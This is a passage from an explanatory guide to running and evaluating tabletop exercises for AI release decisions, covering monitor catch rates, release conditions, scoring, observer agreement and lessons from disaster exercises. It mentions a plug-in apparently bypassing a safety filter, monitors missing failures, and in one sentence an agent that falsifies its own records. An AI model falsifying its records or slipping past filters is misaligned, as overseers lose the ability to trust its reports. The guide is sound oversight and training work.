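The threshold is ten because a model at the limit would average 24 confirmed failures over two days, and reviewers have already confirmed 15. Wednesday's count will reach ten about 93% of the time if the true average is 25 failures a day, and about 8% of the time if it is only ten a day. The release authority should also state that, if the estimates hold, waiting will lead to about 13 additional serious failures compared with the older version.

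Restricting now is probably better in this case, because a serious failure could contribute to someone's death and the switch is easy to undo. An observer should still give full credit for waiting if the release authority explains the trade-off and sets conditions like these.

One weak answer is "The model passed its safety test and we're under the limit, so we'll keep monitoring." A team that gives this answer treats 300 clean tests as proof, ignores the failures the monitor missed, and doesn't name any finding that would lead it to act. Another weak answer is "It's 25 and the limit is 20, so withdraw the assistant." Here the team treats a rough estimate as a fact and takes the product away from everyone, when the evidence concerns only sensitive conversations.

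A strong answer might be:

> "Our test found no failures in 300 conversations, so it only shows that the failure rate is probably below about 1%. We approved the release on condition that failures stay below 1 in 10,000, or 20 a day, including any we miss. Reviewers confirmed 15, and the monitor seems to catch about 60%, so the real number is probably nearer 25. That's one day's data and I could be wrong, but I think the condition has probably failed. I'll move sensitive conversations to the older version at noon and ask for a full replay by Friday."

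### The decision record

This record uses the same fields as the decision card and separates the three kinds of evidence. It is filled in as if the release authority had chosen to restrict.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Choice | From 12:00 on Wednesday 12 May, the older version answers all sensitive conversations. The new version handles everything else |
| Decided by | The release authority, at 10:55, under her power to restrict a release |
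| Release condition in doubt | At most 1 serious failure in 10,000 sensitive conversations |
| Observed: evaluation evidence | No failures in 300 test conversations, so the 95% upper bound is about 1%. The monitor caught 30 of 50 planted failures |
| Observed: governance evidence | The approval of 10 May limits all failures, including those nobody finds. The older version's approval is still valid |
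| Observed: operational evidence | On Tuesday 11 May there were 200,000 sensitive conversations, 1,015 alerts and 15 confirmed failures |
| Inferred | About 25 failures on Tuesday against a limit of 20. About 80% confident that the average is above the limit, assuming real failures are as easy to catch as planted ones |
| Objection | Product lead: Tuesday may have been unusual because people were testing the new model, and the older version gives less helpful replies |
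| Reversal | Six or fewer confirmed failures when the new version replays 200,000 sensitive conversations, if the catch rate is still about 60%. Evaluation lead to report by Friday 14 May, 17:00 |
| Gap to fix | The approval doesn't explain how to allow for missed failures. Governance lead to propose wording by Wednesday 19 May |

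## Measuring whether participants learned

A good decision record shows that a team connected the evidence in one case, perhaps after a few hints from the facilitator. The same people may not manage it in a real release review three months later. To find out whether they can, an organiser has to collect data before, during and long after the exercise, and few published studies have done all three.

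### Kirkpatrick's four levels, and one more

People who evaluate training often use a model that Donald Kirkpatrick introduced in 1959. Its four levels are reaction (what participants thought of the training), learning (what they now know or can do), behaviour (whether they work differently) and results (whether the organisation has changed). De Rooij, Belfroid and colleagues (2020), in *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control*, note that the first two are easier to measure, but that changes in behaviour or in the organisation are a better sign that the effect will last.

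Decisions made during a tabletop fall somewhere between learning and behaviour. A release authority who withdraws a simulated plug-in has done more than answer a quiz, but she hasn't yet changed how she handles real releases. Prashanth and colleagues therefore added a level, 2+, for structured assessment of performance during the exercise.

| Level | Evidence in release governance | How it can mislead |
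|---|---|---|
| Reaction | A questionnaire straight after the session | People can enjoy a session and learn nothing |
| Learning | Written answers on a new case, before and after | The second case may be easier |
| Performance in the exercise | Observers' scores for the decision cards | The facilitator or one strong colleague may have made the connections |
| Behaviour | Records of real release reviews, months later | A new form may have improved the records |
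| Results | The share of release conditions with a current test and a named owner, or the time an alert takes to reach the release authority | Other changes at the company may be responsible |

A high score at one level doesn't guarantee a high score at the next. If the release authority discovers during play that she misread her own approval, she may dislike the session but learn a lot from it. Rising confidence is harder to interpret, because if she feels surer of herself but reads test reports no better than before, the exercise may have made her next decision worse. The reaction questionnaire is more useful for finding out whether people understood the documents and whether anyone held back an objection.

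Evaluators also need to choose carefully which results to measure. A company that withdraws more models hasn't necessarily improved, and recorded incidents may rise because monitoring staff now catch more of them. De Rooij and colleagues count new procedures as organisation-level change, but staff may ignore them.

An organiser doesn't need evidence at every level. If participants spend an hour tracing release conditions to their tests, a short written quiz may be enough. But a company that tells its board that exercises have improved its release decisions needs evidence about real decisions.

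### A scale for linking evidence

This scale measures the whole skill, while each of the five learning goals covers a separate part. Observers score each answer from 0 to 3 on how well it links evaluation, governance and operational evidence. A link counts only if the answer explains how one piece of evidence bears on another and the documents support that explanation. The sample answers respond to the screenshot in which the coding assistant's plug-in appears to produce attack code.

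| Score | What the answer does | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Uses no relevant evidence | "Let's escalate it and keep an eye on things." |
| 1 | Uses relevant evidence but makes no correct link | "The red team couldn't get any attack code, so the screenshot is probably fake." |
| 2 | Correctly links two kinds of evidence | "The approval requires the filter in every product. If the screenshot is real, the plug-in may be bypassing it." |
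| 3 | Correctly links all three, and says how strong the evidence is and what should happen next | "The approval requires the filter in every product, and the plug-in may be bypassing it. The red team tested only chat, so its result doesn't settle this. One screenshot is weak evidence, so the evaluators should try to reproduce it within the hour, and the release authority should hear about it now." |

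The second answer would score 1 even if the screenshot turned out to be fake. The score also doesn't depend on which action a player chooses, so two players could both score 3 even if one wants to switch the plug-in off at once and the other wants to wait an hour for the evaluators.

When an inject has no bearing on the approval, a player earns full marks by explaining why it affects no release condition. Without such injects, a player could score well by claiming that every inject affects the approval.

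When players have separate packets, nobody can link a document they haven't seen, so observers should score the release authority's decision card as the group's work and note beside the score how many hints the group needed. A group can score 3 every time even if the governance lead makes all the connections. To learn what each person can do, the organiser has to test them individually with the complete file.

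Software can do part of the scoring. In the cybersecurity exercises that Švábenský and colleagues ran, a simple script gave a team 2 points for completing an important step, 1 for an optional step and 0 for a missed step. A release exercise could similarly log when someone told the release authority about the plug-in, but a person would still have to judge whether the message made the right connection.

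An organiser can use the probabilities players write down before each discussion to check whether they are too sure of themselves, which the 0–3 scale doesn't measure. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. If the condition had failed, a player who gave failure an 80% chance scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, while one who gave it 20% scores 0.64. Someone who always writes 50% scores 0.25. Three forecasts from one afternoon are far too few to judge a player, since sensible 80% forecasts should be wrong one time in five. The organiser could collect more with a round of ten short alerts, some of them false alarms.

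### Checking that observers agree

The scores mean little if they depend on who gave them, so two observers should separately score the same practice answers before the exercise. The organiser can take these answers from dry runs or write them.

Suppose they score 20 decisions, counting 2 or 3 as "linked" and 0 or 1 as "not linked".

| | Observer B: linked | Observer B: not linked |
|---|---|---|
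| **Observer A: linked** | 10 | 2 |
| **Observer A: not linked** | 2 | 6 |

They agree on 16 of the 20 decisions, or 80%. But two observers who paid no attention to the answers would also agree on some of them. Each observer chose "linked" for 12 of the 20, or 60%. If they had handed out those labels at random, both would have said "linked" 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and "not linked" 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), which makes 52% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they covered:

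kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The same 80% agreement can give a much lower kappa when observers rarely choose "not linked". If both observers had said "linked" on 16 decisions and disagreed on the other four, each saying "linked" on two of them, they would never have agreed that an answer was "not linked". Chance agreement would be 82%, and kappa would be about −0.11. The practice answers should therefore include plenty of bad ones.

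For comparison, Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, had three people classify emails from cybersecurity exercises by the kind of thinking they demanded, from simple acknowledgement to writing something new. Kappa for the three pairs of raters ranged from 0.555 to 0.678, and the paper describes values around 0.6 as commonly acceptable for concepts this ambiguous. The kappa for the two observers in the example is close to that, but it is based on only 20 decisions, so its 95% range runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95.

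The four disagreements are more useful to the organiser than the kappa value. Perhaps one observer accepts "the tests didn't cover this" as a link, while the other wants the player to name the missing product. They should settle this, rewrite the scale and score a fresh set of answers, because agreement on answers they have just discussed proves very little. A version called weighted kappa uses the whole scale and treats scores of 2 and 3 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 0 and 3.

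Kappa can also hide the fact that one observer is stricter than the other. If observer A had said "linked" on all four disputed decisions, agreement would still be 80% and kappa would be 0.60, slightly higher than before, but A would have found links in 70% of the answers and B in 50%. If A then scored all the tests taken before an exercise and B scored all those taken afterwards, participants who had learned nothing would appear to have got worse. Each observer should therefore score a mixture of before and after tests, without knowing which is which.

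### Testing before and after with different cases

The individual test can be short. Each participant gets three one-page documents and two or three injects, and has twenty minutes to write an answer to each without help. They take one test in the week before the exercise and another in the week after. The cases have to differ, because anyone who has spent an afternoon on the coding assistant's plug-in will know where the problem is.

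The second case might involve a translation model. The company approved it on condition that a qualified translator checks every medical text. The evaluators tested only English and Spanish, but a hospital has started using it for Polish. This may be too similar to the plug-in case. If the gap is always something the evaluators didn't test, participants may have learned only to look for that. Each test should therefore include at least one other kind of gap, such as an out-of-date result or a condition that nobody is responsible for.

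Writing two equally difficult cases is hard. The organiser can give both the same number of documents, pages and gaps and test them on colleagues who won't attend, but one may still be easier. Giving half the participants the cases in the opposite order corrects for most of the difference, as these invented average scores illustrate.

| Group | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | Coding assistant: 1.2 | Translation model: 2.0 | 0.8 |
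| Second half | Translation model: 1.5 | Coding assistant: 1.7 | 0.2 |

If everyone had taken the cases in the first order, the organiser would have reported a gain of 0.8. But the translation case is about 0.3 points easier, so the average of the two gains, 0.5, is a better estimate.

A single session usually has too few participants to show whether they learned. If individual gains have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, an average gain of 0.5 among six people has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 1.3, so they may have learned nothing. With 24 people, the interval narrows to about 0.2 to 0.8. A company with small release teams will have to combine results from several sessions, using the same tests and scale each time.

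People may also improve for reasons unrelated to the exercise, such as getting used to the test or reading about a real incident. De Rooij and colleagues point out that excluding outside causes requires a control group. A company can create one without leaving anybody out by splitting 24 people at random into two groups, one doing the exercise in March and the other in June. Everyone takes the test in February and again in April. If the March group gains 0.7 points and the June group, which hasn't done the exercise yet, gains 0.2, then the exercise probably accounts for about 0.5 points of the March group's gain.

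### Checking real release reviews

Transfer, the use in real work of what people learned in an exercise, has to be measured in real reviews. Participants take a written test in a quiet room with three documents already selected for them, but in a real review the release authority may have forty documents and a launch on Friday.

Three to six months after the exercise, the organiser can collect the records of the last ten release reviews before it and the first ten after it. Somebody removes the dates and names, and the two observers score the records on the same 0–3 scale. They check whether each record lists the test behind each release condition, what that test didn't cover, and what monitoring should find if the condition holds.

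Suppose four of the ten earlier reviews link the evidence, and seven of the ten later ones do. If nothing had really changed, chance alone would produce an increase at least this large about 18% of the time. The organiser should describe the result as promising and keep collecting reviews.

The records may also improve without anyone having learned anything. If the after-action report led to a new approval form with a box for "what the evaluators did not test", reviews by people who never attended the exercise will get better too. This helps the company and may matter more than what any one participant remembers. To judge learning separately, the organiser can compare attendees with non-attendees who use the same form, though the attendees may have been more careful to begin with. Records also leave out what people said aloud, so an observer might sit in on a few reviews.

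Follow-up surveys are cheaper. Chambers and colleagues describe a smallpox outbreak exercise in which evaluators surveyed participants again after one month and after six. However, many people don't reply. In an evaluation of American training for the Zika response, reviewed by de Rooij and colleagues, all 120 participants completed the surveys before and after the training, but only 59 completed the follow-up. Those who reply may be the ones who got the most out of the exercise. People are also poor judges of their own habits, so it is better to ask them to send the last review in which they questioned a test result than to ask whether they now question test results.

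### What studies of exercises have measured

There is less research on whole exercises than on debriefs, and much of it concerns health emergencies. Two reviews counted how many studies measured each level. Prashanth and colleagues covered 13 studies of tabletops for mass-casualty incidents, and De Rooij and colleagues covered 62 evaluations of education, training and exercises for infectious disease control. A study that measured several levels appears in several columns.

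| Review | Studies | Reaction | Learning | Performance in the exercise | Behaviour | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prashanth and colleagues | 13 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| De Rooij and colleagues | 62 | 45 | 45 | No separate count | 9 | 4 |

In both reviews, only about 15% of the studies measured behaviour. De Rooij and colleagues accepted participants' own reports as evidence of learning and behaviour, so the share of studies with independent evidence is probably lower.

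Prashanth and colleagues' figures are even less encouraging for release governance. All the studies that measured behaviour or results were about coordination between organisations. None of the seven studies of team decisions, the closest match to a release exercise, followed participants into their real work. The review's only randomised trial compared virtual-reality triage training with traditional methods among 83 paramedic students in Thailand, so it couldn't show whether an exercise is better than no exercise. It was also the only study that retested participants later, and the delay was one week.

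The exercises may still have worked. Prashanth and colleagues point out that disasters are rare and unpredictable, so researchers can seldom observe whether training changes how people behave in one. They suggest repeating scenarios, giving participants short written cases later, or auditing decisions at intervals. AI developers should find such audits easier than ambulance services do, because they regularly review releases and keep records.

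The quality of the evidence is also a problem. Of the 15 public-health studies that Chambers and colleagues reviewed, six met more than half of the quality criteria and two met all of them. Some of the others may have been better than their scores, because a study could lose marks for not describing its methods. Many didn't explain how the researchers had collected or analysed their data, or what part they had played in the exercise. The researchers' part matters because most of the lessons came from people who had developed the exercise or taken part in it. Chambers and colleagues were looking for advice on design, so their review can't show how well exercises work.

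The most direct evidence that learning from an exercise carries over to a real incident comes from a British study that Prashanth and colleagues summarise. In the study, 125 hospital staff, ambulance staff and emergency planners took part in an exercise about a suicide bombing and a gun attack. Soon afterwards, in May 2017, a suicide bomber attacked the Manchester Arena. Participants reported using knowledge from the exercise in the response, and the researchers observed improvements in how the system distributed casualties among hospitals.

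This is rare and valuable evidence, but it can't establish that the exercise caused the improvements. There was no control group, and people who have just been through a frightening night may give an earlier exercise too much credit. The exercise was also unusually close to the real attack in timing and content. A release team that practised on a faulty plug-in might benefit much less from that exercise if, a year later, it has to deal with an agent that falsifies its own records.

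Prashanth and colleagues wonder whether training works better shortly before the event, though they call this unconfirmed. They suggest testing the idea on hazards that people can forecast, such as hurricanes. A model launch is easier to forecast than a hurricane, so a developer could test the idea by running some exercises two weeks before a launch and others six months before, then comparing the release reviews.

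Cybersecurity tabletop exercises are common, but few studies examine what people learn from them. For *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises*, Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2024) screened 140 papers and reviewed 14 in detail. Only three covered assessing the people involved, and one of those was about facilitators' mistakes. Six evaluated the exercise itself, mostly through discussions, participants' reflections and surveys, but none of the six reported using a specific research method. Vykopal and colleagues searched a single database up to July 2023, so they may have missed some work. Their review has only two papers in common with an earlier one from 2020, which also included commercial products.

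Only one of the 14 papers proposed a structured way to assess participants. Its designers tried it at a water management centre in 2015. They defined in advance what participants should visibly do, and observers then judged whether each action was timely, accurate, relevant, complete and cost-effective. The observers could only answer yes or no, and the designers planned to move to a four-point scale. Yes-or-no judgements would probably also be too coarse for release exercises, because they can't distinguish a participant who links two kinds of evidence from one who links all three.

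Borchers and colleagues, who appear to have studied the same 23 teams as Švábenský and colleagues, tested whether scores of this kind predict success. They compared the thinking each task required with the thinking shown in a team's emails. Each step of mismatch cut the odds of completing the task by about 35%, but the mismatch and the type of thinking together explained only about 4% of the variation in success. A model that used the full text of the emails and the logs of teams' actions predicted success much better. An organiser should therefore keep the original answers as well as the scores, because a single number leaves out most of what a team did. The study measured performance within the exercises, so it doesn't show whether the teams would do better in a real incident.

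### Studies of AI exercises, and a design worth borrowing

No controlled study of an AI governance exercise appears to have been published. The closest work is a classroom study by Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023), *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness*. The database is a public collection of reports of harm or near harm from AI systems. In an 80-minute class at an American university, each student looked through ten incidents and chose one, then noted who was responsible, who was harmed and how anyone had dealt with it. Teams of four then searched for an incident missing from the database and submitted a report on it.

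Of the 36 students who took part, 30 completed questionnaires both before and after the activity. Two thirds said it had made them more motivated to take the course. Feffer and colleagues also asked which value was most urgent in deploying AI, and answers shifted towards safety and accountability and away from fairness, privacy and transparency. Afterwards, five of the ten students with previous ethics training chose accountability and governance, compared with only one of the 20 without it.

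Feffer and colleagues warn against drawing causal conclusions from this. They had no control group, and two of them also taught the course, so students may have wanted to please them. They suspect that students' priorities shifted because the database contains so many incidents such as self-driving car crashes. If so, the answers partly reflect which incidents the students read about. Similarly, participants who spend an afternoon on a release exercise about a broken filter will probably rate filters as more important the next day. The study also measured what students cared about, and someone can care deeply about accountability without noticing that a release condition has failed.

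Role-play has a longer record, but the evidence that participants learn from it is no stronger. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) described an early version of Intelligence Rising after more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants. Based on preliminary findings, Avin and colleagues called role-play a promising way to train people. Five years later, Gruetzemacher and colleagues still relied on facilitators' observations.

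For a proper comparison, developers could borrow the design of a tabletop exercise proposed in *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (Scala, 2026). Scala designed the exercise to test a new method of analysing online manipulation campaigns, but has not yet run it. All participants would follow the same simulated campaign through nine stages. One group would analyse each post or account separately, another would first try to establish who was behind the campaign, and a third would use Scala's method, which groups related posts, accounts and websites together before anyone knows who is responsible. At every stage, participants would list other explanations, state how confident they are and how serious the harm could be, recommend a response, and say what evidence would change their minds.

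The three approaches have close equivalents in release governance:

| Approach in Scala's design | Equivalent for a release team | Instruction to players |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse each incident separately | Alert first | Deal with each alert and close it |
| Find out who is responsible first | Cause first | Find the root cause before you reconsider the approval |
| Group related evidence early | Condition first | After each inject, say which release condition it affects and how strongly |

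The organiser would assign teams to the three approaches at random and give them the same evidence file, injects and time. The 0–3 scale can't be the main measure here, because it scores teams on what the "condition first" teams have been told to do. Those teams would probably score highest even if their decisions were no better. Scala's list of measures has a similar weakness, because it includes the time a team takes to form the kind of hypothesis that only one group has been taught to form.

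Fairer measures would be how long a team takes to restrict an unsafe product, how often it restricts a safe one, and how accurate its probability estimates are. Each team would need to play at least one case with a safe product and one with an unsafe product. A developer would also need many teams. For example, if teams using the same approach typically differ by 15 minutes in how long they take to restrict an unsafe product, then with four teams per approach, two approaches would have to differ by about 26 minutes before the organiser could rule out luck with the usual 95% confidence. With 12 teams per approach, a difference of about 13 minutes would be enough. But comparing three approaches would then take 36 teams, so several companies would probably have to run the same exercise and share their scores.

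## Common pitfalls and how to act on the findings

Even an exercise with good measures can go wrong if the wrong people attend, the scenario gives away its answer, or nobody acts on the results. An organiser can catch most of these faults by checking the note-taker's log or the decision cards, without a formal study.

### Faults in design and play

Sometimes nobody at the exercise can make the release decision, because the person with that authority is busy or doubts that the exercise matters, and sends a colleague to take notes. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* (Farahmandnia, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 23 managers in Iran's health system who had experience of disaster exercises. One said that managers stayed away, which showed staff that the exercises were unimportant. Another said that managers who did attend only wanted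 their names on the list of participants. The researchers warn that their results may not apply elsewhere, but executives in other countries are overloaded too.

When the person who can make a decision is absent, participants fill the decision cards with recommendations or with "we'd have to ask her". The report then lists tasks for people who weren't there. Chambers and colleagues also found that gaps in attendance can lead to wrong assumptions about what the missing people do and can do. Before sending invitations, the organiser should write beside each decision the name of the person who can make it. If that person and her deputy both decline, the organiser should move the date or drop the decision from the exercise. If she cancels that morning, the group can still explore the options and send her its questions, but the session no longer tests the plan.

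A scenario may have one obvious right answer, usually because the designer started with a lesson and gave only the other options drawbacks. Players then write the same answer on their slips before anyone has spoken, and leave the objection field on the card empty. Agreement is fine when players are looking up a fact, such as which test supports a condition, but when they are making a decision, the popular option needs a real drawback. For example, switching off the coding assistant's plug-in becomes a harder choice when a hospital's engineers phone to say they are using it to repair the appointment system. A facilitator who notices the problem only during play can ask each player for a fact that would make another option better, and use the most plausible one as the next inject.

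A group with one strong expert can get every answer right while everyone else learns very little. A real team would rely on her too, but she may be asleep when the real alert comes. The organiser can check for this by comparing the players' slips with the decision card. If four of five players missed that the red team tested only chat, but the card mentions it, one person probably pointed it out. Hurley quotes a consultant to energy companies whose injects include "the CIO got stuck in an elevator". A release exercise can similarly put the evaluation lead on a flight for one round, leaving the others with only her written report. If they can't work out from it what nobody tested, the report needs rewriting.

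Players can also rely on data or tools they wouldn't have in a real incident. Since they don't operate anything, they can say "we'd pull the plug-in's logs" without checking that the logs exist, and they can assume that every tool works immediately and on the first try. An engineer might point out only after reading the report that the company deletes those logs after a day. One of the Iranian managers described a similar problem with a scenario that required each organisation to bring equipment it couldn't supply.

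The facilitator should ask who could produce the log and how long it would take. If nobody knows, the group should treat the log as unavailable for the rest of the session, and an engineer should check afterwards whether it exists. Designers can also deliberately take away a tool, such as the company's chat system, for a round to see whether anyone has the release authority's phone number. Hurley cites advice to include tool failures, and a warning from Howard Foard of Booz Allen that the systems people use to coordinate may be down during an attack.

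Someone has to decide what happens after each choice in an exercise, and a designer who distrusts monitoring may write a scenario in which every team that relies on it fails. Players may then treat the outcome as evidence that monitoring doesn't work. Designers can mislead themselves in the same way. Intelligence Rising is meant both to explore possible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that running it made them much more concerned about an AI race. Their concern may be justified, but it came partly from watching the effects of rules they had helped to write.

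A colleague who disagrees with the designer should therefore review the consequences before the exercise. If one of them thinks staff reviewing each plug-in session would catch an attack 30% of the time and the other thinks 80%, the facilitator can roll dice with odds somewhere in between and tell players in the debrief that nobody knows the true figure.

When a session runs smoothly, the sponsor may take it as proof that the company is ready, especially if participants enjoyed it. Some exercises exist mainly to give this impression. The Iranian managers described exercises held to satisfy officials, and Farahmandnia and colleagues cite earlier work on exercises that aimed to finish successfully rather than to find weaknesses. Industry rules that require regular tests may add to the temptation to run such exercises, because an easy scenario can satisfy them.

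An after-action report is suspicious if none of its findings would require anyone to spend time or money. The organiser should tell the board exactly what the exercise covered, for example, "Five people found the failed condition with one hint, during office hours. We didn't test whether the switch-off works or who answers the phone at night." The team should get a harder case next time.

An exercise can also become practice in public relations more than in safety decisions. Executives can easily imagine a bad headline, and a press statement gives them a tangible result. Preparing communications is legitimate, because users need to know what to stop doing and a false statement can cause further harm. Foard gives the lack of a strong crisis communications plan as a good reason to hold an exercise. The political planning at AI companies may be sensible for similar reasons. But writing a clear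 and honest statement is a different skill from judging whether the evidence still supports a release.

The note-taker can detect this by timing the discussion. If players spend forty minutes on wording and five on the test reports, they have practised communications rather than decision-making. A company that needs both skills can hold two sessions. If it has time for only one, the communications lead should write the statement from the completed decision card, using only facts recorded there. She can't write "we have switched off the plug-in" until somebody has decided to do it, and she can't write "customers are safe" without evidence, which the card probably doesn't contain.

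### When nobody acts on the findings

An exercise can avoid all these faults and still change very little. One Iranian manager said that evaluation results were archived and no person or group tried to fix the weaknesses. Another said that a good exercise would reveal problems, but the organisation would repeat it a year later without taking them into account.

In July 2004, in a well-documented American exercise called Hurricane Pam, more than 300 people from federal, state and local agencies and voluntary groups spent about a week working through a simulated hurricane that flooded New Orleans. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter in the US Senate's report on Hurricane Katrina, describes a scenario with 67,000 deaths and at least 200,000 people needing evacuation after the storm. Planners usually write a plan before testing it in an exercise, but the Hurricane Pam planners had only six weeks, so they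 used the exercise to write the plan. A contractor produced a 120-page draft by 6 August.

FEMA thought the original proposal for the exercise was too expensive, so Louisiana officials cut six topics, including evacuation before the storm. They believed that other plans covered evacuation and that the money would do more good spent on the neglected period after the storm.

Then the follow-up stalled. FEMA couldn't find $15,000 for travel to a session in September 2004, although by August 2005 it had committed more than $1.5 million to the project. The next workshop was in July 2005. Participants reported that they had finished planning how to distribute supplies but had done less than 10% of the transport planning. New Orleans had reserved buses but didn't have enough qualified drivers, which is the same problem as the imaginary log on a much larger scale.

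The group's timeline called for 600 buses 50 hours before landfall and listed their source as "Local/State/Federal", but no level of government arranged them. Even 600 might have been far too few, since a FEMA official at the workshop had suggested 5,000 a day. The contractor delivered a draft transport plan on 27 August, two days before Katrina struck.

Pam did help, because rescuers followed its plan to take people to nearby high ground first, and some of them went on to medical centres designed during the exercise. But others waited on dry ground for days without food or water because nobody had arranged onward transport. The contractor's president said Pam had saved lives. She had an obvious interest in saying so, but FEMA's former head of response also thought the response would have gone worse without it.

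The Senate chapter concludes that the exercise improved the response, but that governments did too little to act on its plans. The full report, *Hurricane Katrina*, adds that officials used some of Pam's ideas successfully but ignored or inadequately addressed many of its warnings. The House Select Committee's *A Failure of Initiative* also found that implementation of the lessons was "incomplete". Mother Jones' *Remembering Hurricane Pam* (2005) reports that everyone who attended thought the exercise had been a success, and it probably did succeed in finding problems.

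Exercise Cygnus simulated an influenza pandemic in Britain in 2016, a little over three years before Covid-19. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Extract of Document regarding lessons learned from Exercise Cygnus and their implementation* dates from 26 June 2020, so officials were still recording what had been done about the lessons months into the real pandemic. The date doesn't show how many lessons had yet to be implemented.

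The choice of disease may also have mattered. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports criticism of the government for basing its early response to Covid on a plan for influenza. Sally Davies, a former chief medical officer, said she regretted this reliance and that it had left the government less prepared. An influenza exercise can expose weaknesses in an influenza plan, but is less likely to make anyone ask whether they need a different plan. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) found that the health department had failed to consider how to prevent or limit a pandemic caused by a new pathogen, or what damage the countermeasures might do.

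The Inquiry also documents a warning, not from an exercise, that was accepted but led to no progress. In July 2019, the government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, wrote that the national risk assessment didn't adequately capture how one risk can contribute to another. The official who replied agreed that this was worth exploring, but the pandemic began before that happened. The 2022 assessment still didn't appear to mention connected risks, and the Inquiry found no evidence of progress in a government update of December 2023.

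The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's recommendations concentrate on what happens between exercises. It recommends a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. Each government should publish its findings within three months and an action plan within six, and everyone involved in emergency planning should have access to a single online archive of exercise reports and plans. The Inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, gave the four governments six months to respond to her report, according to the Inquiry's *About this module*.

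In its June 2025 updates, the UK Government (2025) marked the recommendation on preparedness reports as closed, but not the ones on holding regular exercises and publishing their lessons. In its response to the Inquiry's second report, it promised to track progress on a dashboard. A dashboard is better than an archive nobody reads, but its usefulness depends on what officials must show before they mark a recommendation as closed.

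### Turning a finding into a changed rule

Two weeks is a reasonable deadline for the after-action report. Six months would be too slow for an AI developer, whose model may have changed several times by then. If an exercise exposes a real fault in a product in use, staff should report it through the normal incident process the same day.

The procedure below follows one invented finding from an exercise on Tuesday 8 June. The monitoring lead received an alert about the coding assistant's plug-in, but the release authority didn't hear about it for forty minutes.

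| Step | What it requires | The plug-in finding |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the failed link | The evidence, the rule it affected, the action that should have followed, and why it didn't | The alert showed attack code from the plug-in. The approval requires the filter in every product, so the release authority should have heard at once. The alert form doesn't mention release conditions, and monitoring staff had never seen them |
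| Assign an owner and a deadline | One person with the time and authority to do the work | The monitoring lead, by Wednesday 23 June. Until then, she phones the release authority about every plug-in alert |
| Choose a test of completion | A result that somebody other than the owner can check | Three analysts who missed the exercise, one of them on the night shift, each receive a test alert. Each must name the right condition and reach the release authority or her deputy within 15 minutes |
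| Change the rule or the monitoring | A change that still works when the people from the exercise are away | The form asks which release condition an alert affects. No new partner can connect until an engineer confirms that the filter blocks a test request |
| Repeat that part of the exercise | The same link in a different story | A 30-minute round on Monday 5 July about a product that copies voices |

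The finding in the table shows that the monitoring lead had the evidence and the release authority could have acted, but nothing connected the alert to the approval.

The company can also look for unfiltered partners automatically. Each day, software compares the number of replies each partner received with the number the filter checked. If a partner received 10,000 replies and the filter checked none, the condition has failed, even if no user has complained. The monitoring lead can build this comparison, but the release authority has to approve the new rule about partners because it changes the conditions of release.

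On 23 June, two of the three analysts pass the test. The night analyst fails because he can't open the approval record, which only the safety team can read. If the test had only checked that the new form was in use, the company would have closed the finding even though nobody could use the form properly at night. The monitoring lead gets him access, and he passes on Friday.

On 5 July, the group works through a new case. The company approved the voice product on condition that it checks for the speaker's consent before copying a voice. One support ticket suggests that the phone app skips this check, and another is about slow replies. The players connect the first ticket to the consent condition within four minutes, without a hint, and explain why the second doesn't affect the approval, so the organiser closes the finding. If the players had missed the link, she would have reopened the finding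 and asked whether the form was really the cause.

Chambers and colleagues cite a recommendation from RAND's work with US health departments to design new exercises around problems that past ones revealed, such as unclear responsibilities, rather than around a type of disaster. They also advise that the discussion of results include people who can make the improvements. One of the exercises they reviewed led to a conference at which the agencies agreed on a regional improvement plan.

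The organiser should keep all findings in one list and check it every two weeks. When the owner of a finding changes jobs, her manager should name a successor that day, since the Iranian managers described losing experience from exercises whenever a manager left. A small budget agreed in advance would prevent a delay like the one over $15,000 in Louisiana. The release authority can decline a fix that costs more than it is worth, but she should write down why and when she will reconsider.

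Most importantly, any open finding about a release condition should go into the evidence file for the next release. The release authority then has to either approve the launch knowing the problem remains or wait until somebody fixes it.

### Honest records and confidentiality

An after-action report that states "our filter may not cover partners' plug-ins" could be awkward in court if somebody later suffers harm. Company lawyers reasonably worry about this, and a common response is to soften the wording until the report mentions only "opportunities to strengthen alignment between teams". Nobody can assign an owner to a finding that vague or test whether the work is complete. People who expect the lawyers to rewrite their remarks may also stop making them.

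In many countries, legal privilege protects some communications between a company and its lawyers from disclosure. It generally covers the legal advice but not the underlying facts, so sending the whole report to a lawyer may not keep the filter problem secret. The details vary by country, so the organiser should agree on the format with a local lawyer before the exercise, when there are no embarrassing findings to protect.

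A workable compromise is to write a findings list and a separate memo containing the lawyer's advice. The list gives facts, owners and deadlines in plain language, without speculation about blame or whether anyone broke the law. It should also distinguish invented facts from real ones, because a stranger reading "attack code reached users on 8 June" might think it had happened. In the plug-in finding, for example, the attack should be labelled as invented and the missing field on the alert form as real.

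The company can set a date for deleting players' slips and the note-taker's log once the findings list is complete, provided that it applies the same rule to every exercise. It must keep them if a real incident, investigation or lawsuit makes them relevant. A precise record of a known problem looks bad if the company ignores the problem, so the best protection is to fix it and record the date of the fix.

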